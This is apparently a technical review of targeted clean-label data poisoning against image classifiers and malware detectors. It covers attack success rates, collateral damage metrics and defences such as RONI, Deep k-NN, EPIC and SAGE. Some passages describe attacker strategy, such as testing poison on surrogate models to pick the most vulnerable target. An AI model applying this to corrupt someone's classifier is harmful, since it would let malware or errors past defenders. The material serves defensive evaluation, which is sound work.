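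In two experiments, Xu and colleagues chose low-EPA images that clean networks still classified correctly by the end of training. When they trained only a final layer, they used only images that every clean run classified correctly at the end. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 49.8% of the high-EPA images and 94.7% of the low-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1.2% and 28.4%. For networks trained from scratch, they compared high-EPA planes with lower-EPA planes that the clean network classified correctly with more than 98% confidence. Gradient matching caused networks to classify 46.8% of the high-EPA planes and 90.5% of the lower-EPA planes as birds. The lower-EPA planes had an average EPA of 0.925, so the clean networks had misclassified them for only about three of the 40 passes.

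The comparison of $\delta$ and $\tau$ used a third, weaker screen. It removed 1,135 of 9,000 image-and-class pairs because the clean model already gave the desired class, but kept images that the clean model had put in some other wrong class.

EPA is much less useful for ordinary targets than for the two groups of 50, which are the top and bottom 5% of each class. On 200 random planes, the correlation between EPA and gradient matching's success rate was only −0.144, so a linear fit on EPA would explain about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, and a linear fit would explain about 26%. EPA can identify groups of unusually hard or easy targets, but an engineer can't rely on it to judge whether a particular image is safe from gradient matching.

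The difference between the groups also depends on the budget. For dogs, it was almost invisible at 1% and large at 0.1%:

| Poison budget | Success on high-EPA dogs | Success on low-EPA dogs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.75% | 96.3% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Some targets remain hard to attack even with more poison. In another experiment, with ten images in each group, raising the budget from 1% to 5% increased success on high-EPA targets only from 63.8% to 72.5%. Attacks on low-EPA targets succeeded 70% of the time with a budget of 0.1%.

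On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, EPA did not reliably predict success. In one test, gradient matching succeeded in 65.6% of runs on high-EPA images, 84.4% on medium-EPA images and 25% on low-EPA images. Xu and colleagues suggest the cause is underfitting, because each class has only 500 training images. But a network of the same design that Schwarzschild and colleagues trained for longer correctly classified 99.98% of the training images and only 58.72% of the test images, which looks more like poor generalisation.

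The TinyImageNet test was also very small, and so was a test on VGG-13, a different network, in which EPA did predict success on CIFAR-10. All the success rates in both tests are multiples of 1/32, which suggests four images per group with eight networks each, so both results are weak evidence.

### Adding samples instead of replacing them

In these attacks, the attacker mostly alters images already in the training set, so each poison image replaces a clean one. An outsider who uploads pictures adds to the set instead. The two methods had nearly the same effect in an appendix by Lu and colleagues, which Xu and colleagues cite when they write that replacement is "notably easier". With a budget of 3%, a logistic-regression model's accuracy on handwritten digits fell by 23.10 points with replacement and 22.97 with addition. For two neural networks, the differences were 0.25 and 0.07 points.

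Those experiments used an indiscriminate attack and removed clean images at random. A targeted attack usually replaces only images of the desired class, so a 1% budget on CIFAR-10 would remove a tenth of that class's clean images. This could affect the results more than removing images at random, so engineers whose pipeline accepts new samples should run the test by adding poisoned images instead of replacing clean ones.

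### Two ways to read an average

The average success rate over random targets may be too pessimistic for someone protecting one important input. If networks trained on clean data classify that input correctly from early in every training run, the attack will probably succeed against it less often than average. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting results on the highest-EPA targets as a worst case, but this is the worst case for the attacker, so a defender who relied on it would underestimate the risk to other inputs.

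An attacker who can choose among several targets may do much better than the average. Suppose a malware author needs only one of three apps to get past the classifier, and the results for planes apply to them. If the three were independent, the chance that the attack always works on at least one would be about 93% ($1-0.4133^3$). The author would still have to find out which one. EPA would predict this poorly for gradient matching, but the author could attack all three on surrogate models and choose the app on which the attack was most reliable.

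### What a test report should include

1. The poison budget as a number, as a share of the training set and as a share of the desired class, and whether the poison was added or replaced clean samples.
2. The largest permitted change to each sample, and how often the label oracle gave the altered samples the label the attacker needed.
3. Which layers the engineers retrained, for how long, and with what random changes to the training data. The report should also state whether the attack allowed for those changes.
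4. What the attacker knew, and the number and design of the surrogate models.
5. How the engineers chose the targets and desired classes, and what several clean models answered for each target. Targets that a clean model already misclassifies belong in a separate list.
6. The numbers of targets and seeds, given separately, with a standard error that allows for repeated runs on the same target.
7. The success rate for each target as well as the average.
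8. How often the target received the desired class, and separately how often it received any wrong class.
9. Results for at least one smaller budget, because a large one can hide differences between targets.

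## Measuring the damage to other instances of the true class

An attack's success rate measures only how often the target is misclassified. But a classifier divides its feature space into regions and gives everything in a region the same label, so an attacker can rarely change the target's predicted label without also changing those of some nearby instances. A detector that learns to accept one malicious app may also accept other malware with similar features. A malware author might welcome that, but it also makes the attack easier to notice.

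### Why the target's neighbours change class too

The effect appears even in a classifier with a single feature. Suppose the classifier computes the mean of each class's training points and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean. The desired class has ten training points with a mean of 0, and the true class has ten with a mean of 10, so the boundary is at 5. The classifier correctly assigns the target, at 5.6, to the true class.

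The attacker adds five points at 4.8. They lie on the desired class's side of the boundary, so the oracle correctly gives them the desired label. The mean of that class moves to

$$\frac{10 \times 0 + 5 \times 4.8}{15} = 1.6,$$

and the boundary moves to $(1.6 + 10)/2 = 5.8$. The target is now on the wrong side, and so is every other instance of the true class between 5 and 5.8.

Suppose the test points in each class follow a normal distribution around the class's original mean, with a standard deviation of 2. The error rate for the true class nearly triples, from 0.62% to 1.79%. Overall accuracy falls only from 99.38% to 99.01%, partly because the boundary has moved away from the desired class, which lowers that class's error rate from 0.62% to 0.19%.

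A more careful attacker could have stopped the boundary just past 5.6, which would have changed the classification of 0.77% of the true class instead of 1.17%. No attacker can do better against this classifier, because changing the target's classification also changes that of every instance between 5 and 5.6.

A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each new point the label of the closest training point. Suppose the closest training points of the two classes are at 4.0 and 6.4, so the boundary is at 5.2. Adding one point at 5.0 with the desired label moves the boundary to 5.7, and the classifier then gives the target that label. This changes the predicted label for 0.76% of the true class, and the attacker needs one sample instead of five.

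The two classifiers differ more when there are more features. Suppose every point has a second feature, and both class means and all the poison are at 0 on it. The nearest-mean boundary is then a straight line at 5.8 on the first feature. A true-class instance at 5.6 on the first feature is reclassified even if its second feature is 8, which makes it quite unlike the target. The nearest-neighbour classifier reclassifies that instance only if the poison sample is now the closest training point. The damage therefore stays near the poison with nearest-neighbour, but runs along the whole boundary with nearest-mean. Drebin's linear SVM also has a flat boundary. A neural network can bend its boundary around a few instances, so the spread of the damage has to be measured by experiment.

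### The Performance Drop Ratio

Suciu and colleagues measure the damage with the Performance Drop Ratio:

$$\mathrm{PDR} = \frac{\text{performance}(h)}{\text{performance}(h^*)}$$

Here $h$ is the poisoned classifier and $h^*$ is the unpoisoned one. A PDR of 1 means no drop in performance. In the nearest-mean example, the PDR for accuracy is 0.996. The PDR can exceed 1 because extra training samples sometimes help. In one of the malware experiments, the attackers' surrogates had an average PDR of 1.04.

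StingRay's attacker computes the PDR on the surrogate and gives up if performance has fallen too far. The paper states this rule in two opposite ways. Its list of constraints requires the PDR to be below a threshold, but its pseudocode abandons the attack when the PDR is below the threshold, and an appendix agrees with the pseudocode. Only the pseudocode makes sense, because the ratio falls as damage grows. The listed constraint would reject an attack that did no damage and accept a ruinous one. The name probably caused the slip, since readers expect a "drop" to grow as things get worse. Elsewhere the paper attributes a "large perceived PDR" to weak surrogates whose ratios were low.

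The result also depends on what counts as performance. For data sets with classes of equal size, Suciu and colleagues use accuracy. Only 4.5% of Drebin's apps are malicious, so a detector that accepted every app would be 95.5% accurate. For data like these they use the F1 score,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of malicious apps the detector catches, $FP$ the number of harmless apps it blocks and $FN$ the number of malicious apps it misses.

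A fixed PDR threshold allows a larger drop in accuracy for a more accurate classifier, although Suciu and colleagues say the ratio reflects that an attacker must keep the drop smaller against a classifier that makes few errors. A PDR of 0.97 lets a classifier with 99% accuracy lose 3.0 percentage points, but one with 78% accuracy only 2.3. The first classifier's error rate rises from 1% to 4%, which users would probably notice, while the second's rises from 22% to 24.3%. An assessor should therefore report the error rates before and after the attack alongside the PDR.

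### What StingRay did to other images and apps

When the attacker knew everything about the classifier, StingRay's average PDR was 0.97 on the image classifier, 0.99 on the malware detector, 1.00 on the exploit predictor and 0.98 on the breach predictor. On the last two, however, the attacker could alter only some of the features. These averages cover the attacks that the attacker would have released after testing them on the surrogate.

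The image classifier was 78% accurate, so a PDR of 0.97 means a loss of about 2.3 percentage points, or about 230 more errors in 10,000 test images. (Rounding in the PDR alone means the number could be anywhere from about 200 to 270.) Suciu and colleagues traced the drop to test images that resembled the target and that the classifier now assigned to the attacker's desired class, which is direct evidence of the neighbour effect in a neural network.

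They don't report how many of those images belonged to the target's true class. If all of them did, then with ten classes of 1,000 test images each, the 230 errors would reduce that class's recall, the share of its instances that the classifier gets right, by 23 points. A reader who sees only "0.97" would not suspect a loss of that size. In general, when $K$ classes are equal in size and one suffers all the damage, its recall falls $K$ times as far as overall accuracy.

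The training procedure may have caused some of the drop. The attack kept updating a trained network with batches in which at least one image in eight was poison, and Suciu and colleagues warn that too many poison images combined with a high learning rate can make the attack indiscriminate. A control run with the same number of updates on clean images would have separated the effect of the poison from the effect of further training. The PDR on the real classifier stayed between 0.95 and 0.97 in all eleven settings, so limits on the attacker's knowledge or leverage made little difference to the damage.

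For the malware detector, a PDR of 0.99 means that F1 fell from 94% to about 93%. Suciu and colleagues do not report missed malware and false alarms separately, so converting this drop into a number of apps requires assumptions. Their test set held about 2,224 malicious apps. If the clean detector caught 94% of them, 94% of the apps it blocked were malicious, and the number of false alarms stayed the same after the attack, then the poisoned detector would miss about 40 more malicious apps (between 20 and 60, allowing for rounding). That is nearly 2% of the malware but less than 0.1% of all the apps in the test set. If false alarms also fell, as errors in the desired class did in the nearest-mean example, the detector could miss even more malware with the same F1.

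The poison made up about 0.1% of Drebin's training set, a far smaller share than in the image batches. Drebin's large number of rare features also helped StingRay, which could shift many weights slightly and leave the classification of most other malware unchanged. These results therefore don't show that linear classifiers confine the damage better than networks do.

Attackers with little data overestimated the damage they would cause. When the attacker had 851 training apps and could change only manifest features, the average PDR was 0.67 on the surrogate and 0.99 on Drebin. Successful attacks in that setting used about 50 poison apps, which is 6% of the attacker's training set but only 0.06% of Drebin's 85,148 training apps. An attacker who insisted on a high PDR would have called off attacks that did little damage to Drebin.

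### One instance or its whole class

Suciu and colleagues conclude that neural networks have a "fine-grained boundary" between an attack on one instance and an attack on its class, and that even an attacker who knows everything can't easily find it. They suggest that the attacker could make the poison more specific to the target by comparing features in a different layer or by changing how much each image may differ from its original. They did not test either change, which would require more poison samples.

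Earlier research found that neural networks can memorise training images with random labels. Suciu and colleagues suggest that poisoning may exploit this ability, so that the network memorises a wrong answer for the target and still generalises normally elsewhere. They call their results consistent with such "selective memorization" but leave a rigorous test to future work.

Their own image results fit poorly with the idea that the network memorised an answer for the target alone, because it also misclassified images that resembled the target. The target is also absent from the training set, so even a network that memorises the poison images has to generalise from them to the target. A weaker version remains plausible, in which the network generalises over a very small region. If that is right, errors should become much rarer as test images become less similar to the target.

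Two later results suggest that the region can be small. Schwarzschild and colleagues tested feature collision and Convex Polytope on a mirror image of the target, and both usually failed on it, even though a person would consider the mirror image closer to the target than almost any other picture. In MetaPoison, Huang and colleagues plotted a network's last-layer features at several points as it trained from random parameters on data with 50 poison images. As training gradually separated the two classes, the target moved from its own class into the other. However, the plot shows a single successful attack in two dimensions, and a few neighbours could have moved with the target without being obvious.

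### From one target to many

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes each type of poisoning using two distributions. The attacker wants the classifier to make errors on inputs from the target distribution and to perform as before on inputs from the collateral distribution.

| Attack | Target distribution | Collateral distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | All data | None |
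| Targeted | One chosen instance, or a few | All other data |
| Backdoor | Data with the trigger added | Data without the trigger |
| Subpopulation | A group of similar instances | All data outside the group |

The subpopulation attack is their own addition, between an attack on one instance and an attack on everything. A filter function $F$ defines the group, with $F(x)=1$ for its members and $F(x)=0$ for everything else. The damage is the rise in the error rate on each side:

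$$\text{target damage} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{1}(h(x)\neq y)-\mathbb{1}(h^*(x)\neq y)\,\big|\,F(x)=1\bigr],$$

$$\text{collateral damage} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathbb{1}(h(x)\neq y)-\mathbb{1}(h^*(x)\neq y)\,\big|\,F(x)=0\bigr].$$

Jagielski and colleagues estimated both on test instances that the attacker had not seen. They formed groups either from recorded attributes, such as age and race, or by sorting instances into 100 clusters based on features computed by a network. In their main attack, the attacker adds instances from the group to the training set under a wrong label. This requires control of the labels, so the attack's strength is weak evidence of what a clean-label attacker could do. The results are still relevant here because they show how much damage appears outside a small group when the attacker targets only that group.

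The next table gives the average, in percentage points, for the five worst-affected clusters in each experiment. The number of poison samples equalled the size of the cluster.

| Data and model | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 32.7 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, large network | 61.6 | 1.3 |
| Face photographs, final layer only | 13.2 | 0.3 |
| Face photographs, whole network | 38.5 | 2.9 |
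| Income records, small network | 34.3 | 1.4 |
| Film reviews, last layers only | 2.9 | −0.3 |
| Film reviews, whole network | 12.9 | 0.5 |

A low collateral rate can still mean more errors outside the targeted cluster than inside it, because the rate applies to about a hundred times as many instances. An average CIFAR-10 cluster contains about 100 of the 10,000 test images. At the rates for the large network, the attack would cause about 62 errors inside such a cluster and about 130 outside it. For the face photographs with the whole network retrained, the estimate is 23 errors inside and 170 outside. Some of the outside errors may be due to ordinary variation between training runs, which would also explain the negative figure for film reviews. When the attack has a single target, two extra errors elsewhere are enough to outnumber the intended one.

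On CIFAR-10, target damage was nearly twice as high for the large network as for the small one, while collateral damage was the same. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that larger models may learn boundaries more specific to each group. If so, stronger models could make this kind of damage harder to see in an average. The results on face photographs support this idea less, because collateral damage rose with target damage.

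They also prove that a learner is exposed if it decides the label of each group separately, as a nearest-neighbour classifier roughly does. With $n$ training samples in $k$ groups, some attack of at most $n/k$ samples will make such a learner return a different classifier more often than not. This is because the smallest group has at most $n/k$ members, and an equal number of wrongly labelled copies can outvote them. A clean-label attacker cannot do this, because the oracle would label the copies correctly. Local decisions can still help that attacker, as in the nearest-neighbour example, where one correctly labelled point was enough to capture the target.

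Jagielski and colleagues ran one clean-label test, using gradient matching, the attack by Geiping and colleagues, against 30 CIFAR-10 images at once. The attack could alter 1% of the training images, changing each pixel value by up to 16 levels. On average, it caused errors on 7.2% of the 30 images when they were picked at random from one class and 13.4% when they all came from one cluster within a class. Among the ten most effective of the 24 attacks in each condition, the error rates were 11.4% and 26.4%. They found a similar pattern with Koh and Liang's attack, which changes a single training image. In the five most successful of ten attempts, it caused errors on 24% of the dog pictures in a random set and 60% of those in a cluster.

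Similar instances are thus easier to move together, as the boundary argument predicts. But 13.4% is far below the 90% that Geiping and colleagues reported for single targets under the same pixel limit. Most of the 30 neighbours did not move even when the attacker was trying to move all of them, so gradient matching against one image is unlikely to also move a large group of similar images, although it could still move the two or three closest ones.

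Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on the same range of aims: more than ten altered views of one target, five different targets, the whole class of birds, and every class. For the last two, they trained the poison against random samples of held-out images and measured success by the increase in the error rate. The attack reached double-digit success rates on the altered views and the five targets, but raised the error rate by only a few percentage points on the bird class and on the whole data set. They attribute the difference to the number of images that the poison has to affect at once.

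An attack on one bird would presumably do less damage to birds in general than an attack designed to harm them all, so as a rough upper limit, MetaPoison is likely to lower accuracy on the whole class by no more than a few percentage points. That drop could still include all of the target's close neighbours, since three points is 30 birds in a test set with 1,000 birds.

### Whether a targeted attack leaves a trace

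Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write that targeted attacks "leave no footprint at the distribution level", and argue that defenders should therefore identify the most vulnerable inputs in advance. Their paper, *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (a revised version of *Not All Samples Are Equal*), also makes the weaker claim that such attacks leave little evidence in overall performance metrics.

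The weaker claim, that targeted poisoning leaves overall accuracy mostly intact, has good support. Huang and colleagues trained 72 networks at each of three poison budgets (0%, 0.5% and 5%), with the same picture of a bird as the target. At 5%, almost every network classified the bird as a dog, but validation accuracy levelled off at about 80% for all three budgets, and the curves were indistinguishable. In their other experiments, overall accuracy fell noticeably only when 10% of the training images were poison.

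Those curves can't establish the stronger claim. If 20 birds that resembled the target had also changed class, that would be 2% of the birds, but accuracy on all 10,000 images would have fallen by only 0.2 points, too little to see among overlapping curves from dozens of networks. The experiments by Xu and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because they reported results for the targets but no error rates for other images. StingRay's results on CIFAR-10 are a counterexample to the claim, at least for an attack that updates a network with so much poison per batch.

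Small changes in accuracy also need to be compared with the clean classifier's error rate. Shafahi and colleagues measured an average fall of 0.2 percentage points on the dog-and-fish task, where the clean classifier made errors on only 0.5% of images, so poisoning raised the error rate by about two fifths. It is impossible to tell from the average whether the extra errors were close to the target.

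A stable average does not rule out damage to other instances of the true class, because the damage may be concentrated near the target. Engineers may be able to find it by measuring in that region, which is easiest in a test where they chose the target themselves.

### Measures to report

For a baseline, the engineers should retrain the classifier several times on clean data, using the same procedure and amount of training as in the poisoned runs. Two networks trained on identical data still disagree on some inputs, and even a clean network assigns some true-class instances to the desired class. If the attacker adds samples instead of replacing them, the baseline should include the same number of additional ordinary samples of the desired class. Otherwise the comparison mixes the effect of the poison with the effect of a larger class.

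The engineers should report recall separately for each class, so that an improvement in the desired class doesn't hide a loss in the true class. They need both figures because a shifted boundary would lower one and raise the other.

**Confusion between the true and desired classes.** Recall counts errors of every kind, but the poison pushes instances towards one class in particular. The relevant cell of the confusion table is

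$$C(h) = \Pr\bigl[h(x)=y_d \,\big|\, y=y_t\bigr],$$

the share of true-class test instances, leaving out the target, that receive the desired class. It is best to compare classifiers instance by instance. Suppose that, out of 1,000 true-class images, 35 receive the desired class only from the poisoned network and 15 only from the clean one. The net increase is 20, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{35+15}\approx 7$, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. The engineers should make the same count between pairs of clean networks to see how many images change class through retraining alone.

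**Errors by distance from the target.** For a distance $r$, the engineers can compute

$$E_r(h)=\Pr\bigl[h(x)=y_d \,\big|\, y=y_t,\ D(x,t)\le r\bigr]$$

and plot it for increasing $r$. A curve that falls quickly would support the idea of selective memorisation, and a flat one would point to an attack on the whole class. For apps, $D$ can be the number of features on which two apps differ. For images, it should be the distance between features computed by the clean network, because poisoned training can move the target relative to its neighbours. With a linear classifier, the engineers should also check instances whose clean scores are close to the target's, since a shifted boundary can affect them however little they resemble it.

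Applied to the nearest-mean example, the measures differ greatly in how much they reveal:

| Measure | Clean | Poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.38% | 99.01% |
| PDR | 1 | 0.996 |
| Recall, desired class | 99.38% | 99.81% |
| Recall, true class | 99.38% | 98.21% |
| True class given the desired label | 0.62% | 1.79% |
| The same, within 0.5 of the target | 0% | 58% |

The last row is the most informative but the hardest to estimate, because only about 18 of 1,000 true-class test instances would lie within 0.5 of the target. About 11 of those would change class. An ordinary test set may contain even fewer neighbours, so the engineers may have to collect more. For a malicious app, they could use earlier versions and other members of the same malware family. For an object in an image, they could take new photographs.

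**Errors in smaller groups.** Recall can fall sharply for one group within a class while the class's overall recall stays about the same. In one attack on the income records, Jagielski and colleagues reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women whose education ended with high school. The attack targeted that group, but accidental damage of the same size would be just as hard to find in class totals. The researchers suggest a diverse and carefully annotated validation set as a possible check, but note that its designers would need to know which groups might be attacked. In a test with a known target, the engineers can start with the groups the target belongs to.

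All these figures should cover failed attacks as well as successful ones. If the attacker in the nearest-mean example had added three points instead of five, the boundary would have moved only to 5.55. The target at 5.6 would still have been classified correctly, so the attack would have failed, but the error rate for the true class would still have risen from 0.62% to 1.31%.

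## Finding the poison samples or weakening their effect

The engineers who run a live pipeline usually don't know whether anyone has attacked it, let alone which input the attacker targeted. They can filter the training set, train in a way that limits the influence of any small group of samples, or wait until someone notices a misclassification and then trace it to its cause.

### What a filter can look for

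Checking the labels doesn't help against a clean-label attack, because the labels are right, so a filter needs some other sign. A poison sample may have unusual raw features, like a harmless flashlight app whose manifest declares ten components found in malware. Its raw features may also look ordinary, while the features a network computes from them place it among samples of the target's true class. Its gradient may differ from those of other samples in size or direction, or the classifier may perform worse when the sample is in the training set. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists published filters based on distance, clusters of learned features, gradients and loss of accuracy.

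An attack can succeed even when each of these signs is weak in every poison sample. The invented malware target with 50 features has a total 2 above the detector's threshold. If 77 poison apps together lower that total by 2, each contributes about 0.026. A filter that tests apps one at a time has to detect an effect this small, which is easily lost among the effects of ordinary apps.

### RONI, tRONI and Micromodels

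RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", is the defence that Nelson and colleagues built for the SpamBayes filter. It trains a classifier on a small set $B$, adds one suspect sample $x$, trains again and compares the two:

$$\text{impact}(x)=\text{performance}\bigl(A(B)\bigr)-\text{performance}\bigl(A(B\cup\{x\})\bigr).$$

If the impact is well above the average for training samples, RONI rejects $x$. The method assumes that a poison sample does noticeable harm by itself and the engineers have a sizable clean set for measuring performance. Suciu and colleagues thought the second assumption was unrealistic, so they tested a version without a clean set, which runs in several rounds and tolerates less harm in each round than in the one before.

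tRONI is a target-aware variant of the Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) defense, for use after someone has noticed a misclassification. It requires the target and its true class.

1. The engineers draw several small subsets of the training set, choosing only subsets from which the algorithm learns to classify the target correctly.
2. They add one training sample to every subset, retrain, and count how many of the new classifiers get the target wrong.
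3. If that share exceeds a threshold, they reject the sample. After testing every sample they start again with a lower threshold.

tRONI uses small training subsets because a single sample has more influence in a small training set. Even so, it can find a poison sample only if that sample can change the classifier's prediction on the target by itself.

Micromodels, a defence for network intrusion detectors, divides the training set by date. It trains one classifier on each period and marks each training sample as safe or suspicious by majority vote of the classifiers. This requires accurate dates and an attack short enough to affect only a few periods.

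Suciu and colleagues tested the three defences against successful StingRay attacks by an attacker with full knowledge. In the next table, "fixed" is the share of those attacks for which the classifier again gave the target its true class after the defence.

| Application | Attack alone | RONI | tRONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 70% success, PDR 0.97 | Not run | Not run | Not run |
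| Malware | 50% success, PDR 0.99 | 0% fixed, PDR 0.98 | 15% fixed, PDR 0.98 | Rejected all training apps |
| Exploits | 6% success, PDR 1.00 | 0% fixed, PDR 0.97 | 40% fixed, PDR 0.67 | 0% fixed, PDR 0.33 |
| Breaches | 34% success, PDR 0.98 | Timed out | 20% fixed, PDR 0.96 | 55% fixed, PDR 0.91 |

RONI and tRONI were impractical on images because they would have had to train over 50,000 networks for each threshold, and Micromodels could not be used because the images had no reliable dates. RONI also timed out on most of the malware attacks, because it often failed to build small training sets that gave correct predictions. The malware figures therefore cover only 97 of roughly 860 successful attacks, and those 97 may not be typical.

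RONI's failure is unsurprising, because StingRay discards samples with a high negative impact, which are the ones RONI looks for. tRONI did best on the exploit predictor, where a successful attack used seven altered vulnerabilities on average, so each mattered more than one of the 77 apps used against the malware detector. Suciu and colleagues also attribute tRONI's success there to the attacker's limited leverage. But tRONI's PDR of 0.67 means that it lowered the predictor's F1 score from 40% to about 27%, whereas the attacks had left the score unchanged. The engineers would do better to treat the samples tRONI flags as suspect than to delete them all.

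The Micromodels defense correctly identified the altered vulnerabilities in the exploit data but fixed no attacks. This is probably because it also marked as suspicious many of the vulnerabilities with known exploits, which were already rare in the data set. A classifier trained without them would tend to predict "no exploit" for everything, including the target, as the attacker wanted. Micromodels worked better for the breach predictor, since many of that predictor's features record events over time, but F1 still fell from 60% to about 55% for more than half of the attacks it fixed.

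### Neighbours in the learned features

*Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that feature collision and Convex Polytope place poison images near the target in the network's last feature layer. A poison image labelled frog and aimed at an aeroplane will therefore have mostly aeroplanes around it. For each training image, Deep k-NN finds the $k$ images with the closest features and discards the training image if its label is not the most common among them.

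The filter removed 799 of 800 poison images from 16 feature-collision attacks, along with 0.6% of the clean images. Against 102 Convex Polytope attacks with five poison images each, it removed all 510 poison images and 4.3% of the clean ones. None of the attacks worked afterwards, and test accuracy in the Convex Polytope experiment was 93.9%, about what the same networks normally reach. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, found 509 of the 510 Convex Polytope poison images but only 395 of the 800 feature-collision ones.

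The choice of $k$ matters because poison images are also one another's neighbours. If $k$ is more than twice the number of poison images, they can't form a majority around any of their own. The engineers don't know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend a $k$ of one to two times the size of the largest class. With a $k$ that large, the filter may fail if the target's true class is small, because that class may have too few images to outvote the poison. The filter's success rate fell when that class had less than about 70% as many images as the others, and recovered when Peri and colleagues copied its images until the classes were equal. Malicious apps made up only 4.5% of the malware data, so this kind of filter would need a similar correction there.

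Deep k-NN may fail if the poison does not lie among examples of the target's class in feature space. Peri and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test any attack designed to avoid their filter. MetaPoison has since produced a successful attack in which the poison images were nowhere near the target in the last feature layer.

Other filters combine several signs of poisoning. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) screens messages between vehicles with a weighted sum of five scores: distance to each class, extreme feature values, the labels of the nearest neighbours, the classifier's loss and the number of near-identical samples. Attack success stayed low and accuracy did not fall, but the attack was aimed at a pattern of messages instead of one target, and it did not adapt to the defence.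 The defence also changes the labels of the most suspicious samples, which in a clean-label attack replaces correct labels with wrong ones. A malware-detection team that relabelled harmless poison apps as malicious could end up blocking other harmless apps.

### Gradients, and why a few poison samples can matter most

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tried different combinations of 500 poison images to find the smallest group that still made an attack succeed. They needed only 8% of the images when they trained a network from scratch, but around 90% in transfer learning. Their explanation is that small changes can bring only some images' gradients close to the gradient the attacker wants, especially when it covers every layer of a network.

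The gradients of these effective poison images became isolated early in training. Each image starts from a different base image, and its gradient moves towards the target's by a different route, so it ends up unlike the gradients of the rest of its class and of the other effective poison images. These images did not have the highest loss or the lowest confidence, so a filter based on either measure removed mostly clean images.

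The EPIC defence looks for isolated training images. During training, it picks a set of central examples in each class, assigns every other image to the central example with the most similar gradient, and drops any central example that has no other images assigned to it. It requires no clean reference data. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the defence, but the main attacks they name were published before it.

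### SAGE: cleaning from verified examples

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, start from a few training images that an expert has verified, some as clean and some as poison. On CIFAR-10 they use 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poison images. They train a feature extractor on a separate collection, CIFAR-100, so the attacker's data cannot affect it. If $z_i$ are the features of an unverified image and $s$ measures the similarity of two feature vectors, its score is

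$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s(z_i,z_j)}\,g_j}{\sum_{j\in G} e^{\tau s(z_i,z_j)}},$$

where $G$ is the verified set and $g_j$ is 1 for poison and 0 for clean. SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. Because clean references outnumber poison ten to one, an image must be clearly more similar to the verified poison. If the similarities within each group were equal, the gap would have to be $\ln(10)/\tau$, or about 0.18 for $\tau=13$. (The paper also gives a value of 3.5 for $\tau$ in what appears to be the same setting, which would require a gap of 0.65.)

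Han and colleagues tested SAGE on feature collision, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching, with 500 poison images among 50,000 and three different limits on how much each poison image could be changed. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 on average, and it also removed between 272 and 506 clean images. Afterwards, feature collision and Bullseye Polytope never succeeded, and gradient matching succeeded at most once in 20 trials. Zero successes in 20 trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

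They also ran the earlier filters on the same attacks. The next table gives the results for gradient matching with a limit of 16 brightness levels. Meta-Sift, a method for selecting clean data, discarded the 1,000 lowest-ranked images in this test.

| Defence | Poison found, of 500 | Images removed, of 50,000 | Attack success | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 897 | 5% | 89.9% |
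| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% | 87.9% |

Deep k-NN found far fewer poison images than in the original experiments. It found more when larger changes to the images were allowed, which suggests that small changes leave many poison images among their own class. EPIC discarded 40% of the training set but only 60 of the 500 poison images, whereas random removal would have caught about 200. EPIC may still have removed most of the effective ones, because according to Yang and colleagues, the ineffective poison images have similar gradients and form large clusters, which EPIC keeps. If 8% of the poison images were effective, the 60 that EPIC removed could include most of those 40, although Han and colleagues did not check.

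The accuracy figures are harder to explain. Deep k-NN removed only 225 images, less than half a percent of the total, yet accuracy fell by almost five points. Removing so few images should not do that, so the defended networks may have differed from the undefended one in some other part of their training. If so, that difference could also explain part of the drop in attack success. With Meta-Sift, the success rate more than halved even though nine tenths of the poison remained. A run that removed the same number of random images would help separate the causes. When Peri and colleagues ran such a control, randomly discarding 10% of the images stopped 12.5% of their feature-collision attacks and 33.2% of their Convex Polytope attacks.

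SAGE's results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poison images and reduced Bullseye Polytope's successes from six in 20 trials to two, without lowering accuracy. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, four clean-label backdoor attacks still succeeded 13% to 46% of the time against SAGE, which matters for malware teams that face both backdoors and targeted poisoning. Han and colleagues discuss attackers who adapt to SAGE, for example by making the poison samples less alike, but did not test any such attacks.

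The method also depends on having verified poison. If 500 of 50,000 training images are poison, an expert who picks images at random and recognises every poison image has to inspect about 200 to find two. If only 16 are poison, the expert has to inspect nearly 5,900. Poison images are also difficult to recognise. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the correctly labelled poison images. At that rate, inspecting the entire training set would find about two of the 16. Verified poison is more likely to come from an earlier incident than from a routine check.

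### The base rate

StingRay's successful attacks on images used an average of 16 poison images. Suppose a filter detects 90% of poison images and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a training set of 50,000 with 16 poison images, it correctly flags

$$16\times 0.9 = 14.4$$

images on average, and wrongly flags

$$49{,}984\times 0.01 \approx 500.$$

Fewer than three in a hundred flagged samples are poisoned. That share depends far more on how rare the poison is and on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate.

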